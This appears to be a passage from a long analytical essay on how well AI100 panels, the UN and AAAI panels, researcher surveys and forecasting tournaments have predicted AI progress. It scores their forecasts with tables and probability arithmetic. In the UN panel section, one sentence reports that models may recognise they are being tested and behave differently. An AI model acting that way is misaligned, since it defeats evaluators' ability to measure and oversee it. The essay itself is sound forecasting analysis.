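AAAI, the society whose 2009 study led to AI100, published another presidential panel report in March 2025. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, led about two dozen researchers who wrote chapters on 17 topics, including reasoning, AI agents and general AI. They also surveyed the wider field and received 475 responses, mostly from academics.

The best-known question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of those who answered, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. About 60% doubted that researchers would soon solve the problem of AI systems stating falsehoods.

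The panel's poll recorded a minority view that a consensus text would have hidden, since about a quarter of respondents did not think scaling was unlikely to succeed. But the scaling question has no date, so there is no deadline by which the majority could be shown wrong. The vagueness of "current AI approaches" is just as much of a problem. Suppose that in 2030 a company builds a system that most people accept as general, using a transformer trained to reason through long problems. The 24% minority could say that scaling had worked, and the 76% majority could reply that the reasoning was a new approach.

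The poll is more useful as a record of opinion. More than two years after ChatGPT appeared, most of the researchers who responded still thought that general AI would need something beyond current approaches. However, the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

### The United Nations panel

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July. Members declared "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and none had to endorse every point. Under this rule a panel can make stronger claims than unanimity would allow, but readers cannot tell from the declaration which points members rejected.

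At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Whether that is fair depends on how clearly the panel warned them. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability or date. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Bengio's other report had already used the term. The two reports share a chair, so their agreement on this point is weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be.

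The panel gave more precise figures for recent progress. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which its designers made especially hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel added that AI systems had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

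Its main forecast is about AI agents. The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel wrote, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. At those rates, going from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a fivefold increase or about 2.3 doublings, would take nine to 16 months. If agents can reliably do a day's work in December 2026, they should be able to do a week's work between about September 2027 and April 2028, so the forecast can be checked before 2031.

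The United Nations panel also explained why such checks are getting harder. Some models may have memorised published test answers during training, and a growing number of tests are too easy to separate a good model from a better one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A forecast that names one of today's tests could become useless long before its deadline.

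### The 2026 AI100 report

The third AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. One of its members, Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, described the work in hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026). Some of the panel met at a conference in Singapore, but most progress came at a writing workshop in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed, including some from the standing committee, which Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto now chairs. Much of the drafting therefore came before the year's most famous mathematical results, although the panel listed mathematics among the fields AI was already transforming.

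Rahwan told hpd that the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had missed the "ChatGPT moment". That is generous, since the report's panel thought the dominance of deep learning might be ending. Rahwan's explanation for the miss is that researchers had expected to need new scientific ideas, but making existing systems larger was, surprisingly, enough. This is probably right about the period up to GPT-4, but it does not explain why the 2021 panel drew so little from the scaling laws it cited. It also leaves out the new methods that made chatbots usable and taught models to reason.

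The 2026 panel expects scaling to matter less. Smith lists among its takeaways that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is shifting to reasoning and run-time computation. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and frontier computing too expensive, and that it expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. Constantin's headline is stronger than the takeaway Smith lists, because a constraint can slow growth without ending it.

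Computation at run time, also called inference-time compute, is the work a model does after training, when someone gives it a problem. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and checks its results before it answers. A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

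1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ.

With 20 attempts this is about 88%, but they take 20 times as much computation as one. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers. It helps less with a business plan or a diagnosis, which can't be checked quickly.

Good evidence supports the panel's concern about data. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. But Epoch AI's *AI 2030* makes the opposite forecast about scaling. It argues that data from images, video and AI systems should make up for the shortage of text, and that AI companies' revenue could pay for much larger training runs if it keeps tripling every year. Those runs would need gigawatts of power, close to the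 average demand of a large city.

The 2021 panel also listed computing power and data among the limits of deep learning, and progress continued anyway, which is a reason to treat this forecast with caution. Its successor has a stronger case in one respect, because it does not expect hand-designed systems to replace neural networks. If it is right about training but run-time reasoning keeps improving, users may hardly notice that scaling has slowed.

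On the economy, the panel wrote that AI is "not yet paying its way". As Constantin reported, it found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns, even though the chipmaker Nvidia alone produced more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, but that spending on computing is also at record levels. By then, the fears of a bubble that the panel mentioned were widespread. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that chip shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, though share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as companies' earnings.

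The panel also expects laboratories run by AI to be normal within a decade, and skilled manual work to stay beyond AI for the foreseeable future. Both could be right, because a laboratory can be built around its machines, with samples in standard trays and every instrument in a known place, while a plumber has to work in whatever kitchen the customer has. The United Nations panel reported that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories had sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. The obstacle to AI-run laboratories may be reliability more than speed. According to the science chapter of the Stanford HAI index, the best agents scored below 20% on tests of replicating whole research papers.

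Claims like the one about manual work have often been wrong. The panel itself observed that the creative industries, mathematics and software development had all been "believed to be beyond" AI's reach. However, the earlier AI100 panels were right to be cautious about home robots. Forecasts that robots will disappoint for another five years have been right more often than forecasts that computers will fail at some kind of desk work.

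In at least one place, the 2026 panel exaggerated how surprising the past five years had been. It described military AI as having been "a hypothetical point of speculation", but the 2021 panel had listed killing at scale among the present dangers of AI.

In its last takeaway, the panel wrote that few people predicted the present state of AI and that, if the pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much." This is in slight tension with the first takeaway, because the pace came from scaling and the panel thinks scaling is reaching its limits. Also, a consistent forecaster can't expect to be surprised in a known direction. For example, someone who gives an event a 30% chance today, but expects to give it 50% next year after seeing more evidence, should already say 50%. Forecasters can reasonably expect large errors without knowing their direction, in which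 case they should give wide ranges. The panel's warning would have been more useful with such ranges.

### Four questions for 2031

The next AI100 panel should report in 2031. The table restates four of the 2026 panel's claims as questions that outsiders could settle by the end of 2031. The thresholds are proposals, and the panel did not choose them.

| Claim | Question | Result that supports the panel | How to settle it |
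|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is meeting data and compute limits | How much more computation did the largest known training run use by the end of 2030 than by the end of 2026? | Less than 16 times as much | Epoch AI's latest estimates on 30 June 2031 |
| AI is "not yet paying its way" | Did OpenAI and Anthropic both make an operating profit in 2030? | At least one made a loss | Audited accounts; no score if either company's are unavailable |
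| AI-run laboratories will be normal within a decade | In what share of 500 randomly chosen chemistry and materials papers from early 2031 did AI choose most experiments and machines carry them out? | At least 9% | Two people read each paper, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Skilled manual work stays out of reach | Has a robot replaced kitchen taps in at least 80 of 100 consecutive homes that were new to it, with nobody touching or steering it? | No | An independent inspector's published report |

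The threshold for scaling is based on past growth. Sixteenfold growth over four years means doubling every year, whereas the rate Epoch AI measured earlier, four to five times a year, would multiply the total by 256 to 625 over the same period. A result under 16 would favour the panel, one above 256 would favour Epoch AI, and anything in between would mean both were partly right.

However, the question leaves out the panel's reasons. Training could slow because data runs short, as the panel expects, or because towns refuse to host data centres. Constantin reported that American voters had rejected such centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the week before the report came out. The boundary between training and running a model is also blurring, since developers train reasoning models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems. The figure also doesn't measure whether AI improved.

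The question about profit loses even more. "Paying its way" could refer to the companies that sell AI, the businesses that use it or the whole economy. If competition forces OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices, both may lose money while their customers benefit. Stanford HAI estimated that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before, and this gain doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The panel was also describing 2026 rather than predicting 2030, so a profit in 2030 would show that the situation had changed without making the original sentence false.

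The forecast for laboratories is hard to check in 2031 because "within a decade" means by 2036. The 9% threshold is a halfway mark, based on the logistic curve. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve like this one, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If "normal" means half of all papers and the share in 2026 is 1%, the curve reaches about 9% in 2031. Somebody would have to measure the 2026 share soon, because the threshold depends on it. A low share in 2031 would count against the panel's forecast without refuting it, and the sample would leave out companies that keep their experiments secret.

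Replacing a tap is a narrow stand-in for skilled manual work, which also includes surgery, hairdressing and laying bricks. A robot might lay bricks well and still be unable to replace a tap. Someone also has to organise and pay for the test, so a "no" could mean that nobody tried. The main weakness is that the question shortens "the foreseeable future" to five years. This makes the claim easier to score but also much more likely to come true, and few roboticists would be surprised if it did.

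None of these questions shows how confident the panel was. A member who was either 70% or 95% sure could have agreed to its sentence about manual work, so nobody can give the sentence a Brier score.

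## Surveys of AI researchers over the same years

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four rounds of the best-known repeated survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers ask people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences for dates and probabilities, so readers can see how much the researchers disagree. The first round closed in late June 2016, about two months before the first AI100 report, and the 2022 round took place nine to eleven months after the second report.

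### Who answered

| Round | Who received the invitation | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the others come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). More than 1,000 researchers took part in the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

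The organisers show each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short. In 2016 each specific task got between 24 and 52 estimates, so a handful of unusual answers could move the result. By 2023 each task got about 250 estimates.

Most people who receive the invitation don't reply, and some refuse because of the content. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. If people who doubt rapid progress stayed away more often, the survey's dates would be too early, but its largest errors have been dates that were too late.

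Researchers' forecasts varied widely with where they had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, which probably made the combined forecast a little later than it would otherwise have been. Seniority and citation counts did not predict researchers' answers.

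Specialists outside machine learning gave similar dates. Toby Walsh, who later joined two AI100 panels, asked AI experts and roboticists an almost identical question in 2017 and got medians of 2061 and 2065. The comparable figure from Grace's 2016 survey was 2057.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Half of the researchers estimate the number of years until a development has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms of the question should agree, so someone who expects an even chance within ten years should answer "ten years" to the first and "50%" to the second.

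Researchers predict later dates for AI milestones when asked for probabilities than when asked to name years. In 2023, those who named years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Answers about narrow tasks differed in the same way in 2016. Researchers who named a year thought AI would have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes by 2020, but those who gave a probability for 2026 also said 50%. One plausible reason is that the probability questions listed periods of up to 50 years, which makes long waits look normal.

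The description of the event affects the forecasts even more. Some researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation. The 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

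*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by noting that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But both questions in the 2023 survey included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption." The order of the questions may have contributed, because respondents first gave dates for the automation of several specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then for all jobs. Whatever the cause, most respondents probably had no firm date in mind for either event.

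### From many answers to one forecast

Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. The curve Fᵢ(t) gives researcher i's probability that the event will happen within t years. They then average the n curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The survey's headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which is different from the average of the researchers' own dates. Suppose one researcher expects an even chance in 10 years and another in 50, and both use the simplest gamma curve, which gives the event the same chance each year until it happens. After 20 years, the first curve has reached 75% and the second about 24%. The average of the two curves is then about 50%, so the combined date is 20 years away, although the average of the two researchers'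 dates is 30 years away.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three of a person's points. But the method has an advantage over a panel's agreed text, because a minority who expect something early raise the combined probability for the early years. In 2016, for example, the headline date was 45 years away, but the combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years.

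### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific tasks. For 21 of them, the date at which the combined forecast reached 50% had passed by December 2026, and the table scores these 21. For those that AI could do by mid-2023, the arrival dates mostly come from *Through a Glass Darkly* by the writer Scott Alexander (2023), who had help from three judges.

| Result | Tasks |
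|---|---|
| Early (10) | Poker; all Atari games; sorting unfamiliar objects into classes; transcribing speech; simple Python code; three kinds of factual question; a school history essay; explaining moves in a game |
| About on time (1) | Learning to sort very long lists of numbers |
| Late or still missing (6) | StarCraft; Angry Birds; half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice; folding laundry; assembling any LEGO set; telephone banking |
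| No clear test (4) | Translating like a fluent amateur; learning to translate speech from subtitled films; recognising an object after one picture; reading aloud like a voice actor |

Some of these scores are debatable. Alexander lists the Atari task as unmet, but in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual test set. StarCraft counts as late because DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 but could not reliably beat the best players. Researchers expected AI to match telephone bankers by late 2024, but in August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing an AI voice system.

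The 11 remaining tasks had later dates, so none can count as late yet. AI has already done three of them. In 2021 it could reconstruct a scene from a new camera angle, about seven years early. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on problems from the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, where the best human had scored 90. The researchers had expected this in 2050. The third task is proving publishable theorems, which they had expected in about 2060. That task includes choosing the theorems, so a strict grader might want more evidence, but the forecast date is still more than thirty years away. Across all 32 tasks, 13 came early, one came on time, six came late and 12 have no verdict.

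The 21 tasks whose predicted dates have passed are a fairer test, because they could have arrived early or late. If early and late arrivals were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would occur about 45% of the time. So there is no good evidence that the 2016 researchers predicted progress that was too slow or too fast overall.

There is better evidence that the researchers misjudged which tasks were hard. Of the eight scored tasks that involve language or code, seven came earlier than forecast and only telephone banking came later. Of the seven that involve games or robots, two came earlier and five later. A difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if the kind of task didn't matter. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because ChatGPT alone was responsible for four of the seven early results in language and code.

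### The argument over the survey's record

Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 survey "mind-boggling". He counted six tasks that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, which suggested no bias in either direction. His most striking example was the school essay, which he listed as both expected and achieved in 2023.

By the dates in Alexander's own table, at least eight tasks were late or overdue, not six. Most of his forecast dates are whole numbers of years from 2016, such as five, ten or 50, so they are probably simple medians from the people who named a year. The combined forecast in the 2017 paper was that AI would be able to write the essay in early 2026, about three years later than it actually could. Researchers' forecasts therefore look slightly too early on Alexander's dates and slightly too late on the published ones.

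Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote a less admiring account on their blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023. They concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts, but they mainly criticized the 2022 survey. They described the 2016 researchers as reasonably well calibrated, though language had advanced faster than expected and games and robots more slowly. Their view of the 2016 survey is close to Alexander's, and later evidence supports the pattern they noticed.

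Alexander also harshly criticized the 2022 forecasts. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after that round closed, and his judges ruled that it could immediately do five of the tasks. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, so all five were already feasible when the researchers answered, which makes the error even larger.

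Some of the researchers' 2022 forecasts were for things that had already happened, because the organisers had kept old tasks on the list to compare rounds. Researchers expected that in 2027 AI would become able to win the World Series of Poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Some respondents may have been misled because they assumed that a survey would ask only about the future, but their answers were no better for tasks that ChatGPT could do, which were not widely known to be solved.

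Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They expected superhuman play at Angry Birds first, but AI had still not achieved it when he wrote.

He suggests that researchers tend to base their estimates on how hard a problem seems, regardless of the year they are asked. If a moderately hard task always seems six years away, researchers asked in 2016 will say 2022 and those asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the task then arrives in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though both groups used the same rule. This is a real possibility, and it would mean that the good results from 2016 were partly luck.

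### How far the forecasts moved

| Event with a 50% chance | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The headline date moved only about two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the transformer and GPT-3. An early summary, *2022 ai expert survey results*, described the expected wait as about eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.

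*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019. It found no significant change since 2016 in when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076. However, the 2019 respondents expected many narrower milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

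The forecast date finally moved after ChatGPT's release, shifting by 13 years between surveys little more than a year apart. The 2023 survey also included authors from more conferences, but this probably explains little of the change, since respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the others.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward 21 of 32 dates and pushed back 11, for an average change of one year. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 results, 15 still had later dates and three had earlier ones. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that dates had typically moved back three years over those six years, about half as far as they would have if researchers had kept predicting the same wait.

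Some delay is reasonable when a task turns out to be hard, as folding laundry did. It is much less reasonable for writing essays and answering factual questions, where programs had improved quickly.

### A famous open problem in mathematics

Respondents to the December 2024 survey gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd describes the task as solving an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

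The word "like" matters for scoring because most open problems are much easier than the seven Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues labelled a similar task "Millennium Prize" in their chart but called it "a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics" in the text. AI met the looser description in May 2026 at the latest, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture. Todd reports that AI seems to have met the stricter one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but formal validation could take several years.

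The forecast was therefore about 28 years too late under the looser description, and also under the stricter one if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up. If the 2024 round kept the survey's usual definition of "feasible", the true date was probably 2025, within about a year of the survey. Some researchers may have given an early solution a substantial chance, but an official who planned around the median date of 2054 would have been badly misled.

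The researchers had some warning, since DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad five months earlier. But Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, so it was reasonable to expect a large gap between them and problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, so they evidently considered mathematics one of the hardest tasks on the list.

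### Researchers and AI100 panels on the same topics

The surveys and the AI100 reports cover only a few topics in ways that can be compared. The table pairs the 2016 report with the 2016 survey, and the 2021 report with the 2022 survey.

| Topic | AI100 panel | Survey | Which was nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 2016 | Autonomous transportation "soon" commonplace | Machines can replace truck drivers by 2027 | Survey |
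| Home robots, 2016 | Cheap robot arms usable at home "perhaps around 2025" | Robots fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by 2022 | Panel |
| Translation, 2016 | Real-time translation near | As good as a fluent amateur by 2024 | Equal |
| Writing and conversation, 2016 | Increasingly human-like dialogue within fifteen years | A good school essay by 2026 | Survey, narrowly |
| Chatbots, 2021–22 | Great potential, no date | Open-ended factual questions by 2027 | Panel |
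| Human-level AI, 2021–22 | Likely to stay very far off without closer ties to the physical world | 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2060 | Survey |

The survey came closer to what happened on three topics and the panels on two, though several of these verdicts are close. The 2021 panel did better than the survey on chatbots partly because it gave no date that could be wrong. On human-level AI, the survey was closer mainly because it allowed some chance of early success, though its central date was still far away. Timing also helped the survey, because the 2022 researchers had seen almost a year of progress that the panel had not.

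Mathematics is missing from the table because the 2021 panel only listed it as an open challenge, which cannot be compared with a date. The panels and the researchers both expected full automation of jobs to be far off, and the evidence so far does not favour either group.

A result of three to two is as close to even as five decisions allow, so it gives no reason to think that surveys beat panels. A comparison this small could hardly show a difference anyway. If the survey and the panels were equally good, one of them would still win all five about 6% of the time. Researchers usually require a probability below 5% before they rule out chance, so it would take six wins out of six, which would happen about 3% of the time.

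## Forecasting tournaments, superforecasters and prediction markets

The researchers who answer Katja Grace's surveys know a great deal about AI, but nobody scores them individually or rewards them for being right. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets do both, and some also recruit superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests. The approach grew out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines. It is still unclear whether the same methods work for questions with distant deadlines.

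### Steinhardt's benchmark questions

In August 2021, a month before the second AI100 report came out, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. MMLU was a 57-subject exam on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. MATH consisted of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. The other two tested recognising actions in videos and classifying pictures that had been subtly altered to cause errors. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, awarded under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities.

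When the contest opened, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tail of their distributions. They had expected the MATH score to be a little over 50% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt at the time because it implied so much progress, but the score reached that level three years early.

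The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. So the size of the error on that date doesn't mean much. The forecasters' belief that any score above 20% was extremely unlikely is more informative.

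Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU error. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety's software had no such limit, and the group still gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by 2026. The Hypermind forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on the altered pictures, however.

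Steinhardt entered the second round as a forecaster. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would probably be enough to get 74.2%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus first, about level with Steinhardt's own forecasts, followed by AI experts in a large tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and then Hypermind.

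This ranking covers only two questions, and Steinhardt, who made it, was one of the forecasters ranked. The tournament did not ask about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its 2024 forecasts against what Metaculus then expected for that year. Still, the finding that experts did better than superforecasters was new. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind, partly because of informal conversations. At least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt suspected that experts do better when they have to write down a number and can win a little money for accuracy.

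### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament in Steinhardt's ranking ran from June to October 2022, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, debated them and could revise their numbers. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity.

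By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* summarises the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

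| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But language models were behind all four, so one mistaken belief about those models could produce four errors. The true odds were therefore much less extreme, though both groups clearly expected too little progress. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

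Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Only a few of the questions were about AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters' caution helped them on other subjects. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the superforecasters were closer. An official who had chosen the superforecasters for their overall record would have had no warning that they were weak on AI.

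The institute also provided the simple baselines that Muehlhauser had found missing from older exercises. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. The "no change" rule scored well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. It would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so a good score on the whole set is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

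Both groups also badly underestimated spending, forecasting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. In their 2023 Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra and Piper predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. Google probably passed the tournament's range in December 2023, since Stanford's AI Index later put the computing cost of training Gemini Ultra at $191 million. A reader of the post found in the tournament's report that the experts, who were the better-informed group, had started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. They therefore ended the four months further from the truth than they began. This is a concern for expert panels, which also rely on discussion to reach an agreed text.

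More of the questions will resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by then, and the experts gave 9%. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so we can't use the results so far to decide whose views about later decades to trust.

### A survey about 2025

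Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, whereas respondents to Grace's 2023 survey had given this an even chance of happening by 2047. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

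| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
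| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because two errors happened to cancel out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Forecasters had a single new result and did not know whether to treat it as the start of a trend.

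The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had assumed that the test would be hard and had not extended the existing trend. Benchmark forecasts also depend partly on what companies will report, and other respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that a model was good at breaking into computers.

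The respondents did worse on consequences than on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few people anywhere expected faster AI progress than they did, and they overestimated public concern. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models, with medians of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge by.

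Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, these ranges contained the answer about 77% of the time on average, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench. That is good calibration for people who had volunteered through a newsletter, and much better than that of the narrow distributions on Hypermind in 2021. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three staff members of the project, which is well known for its scenarios of very rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their worst errors were overestimates of the pace of progress.

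### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

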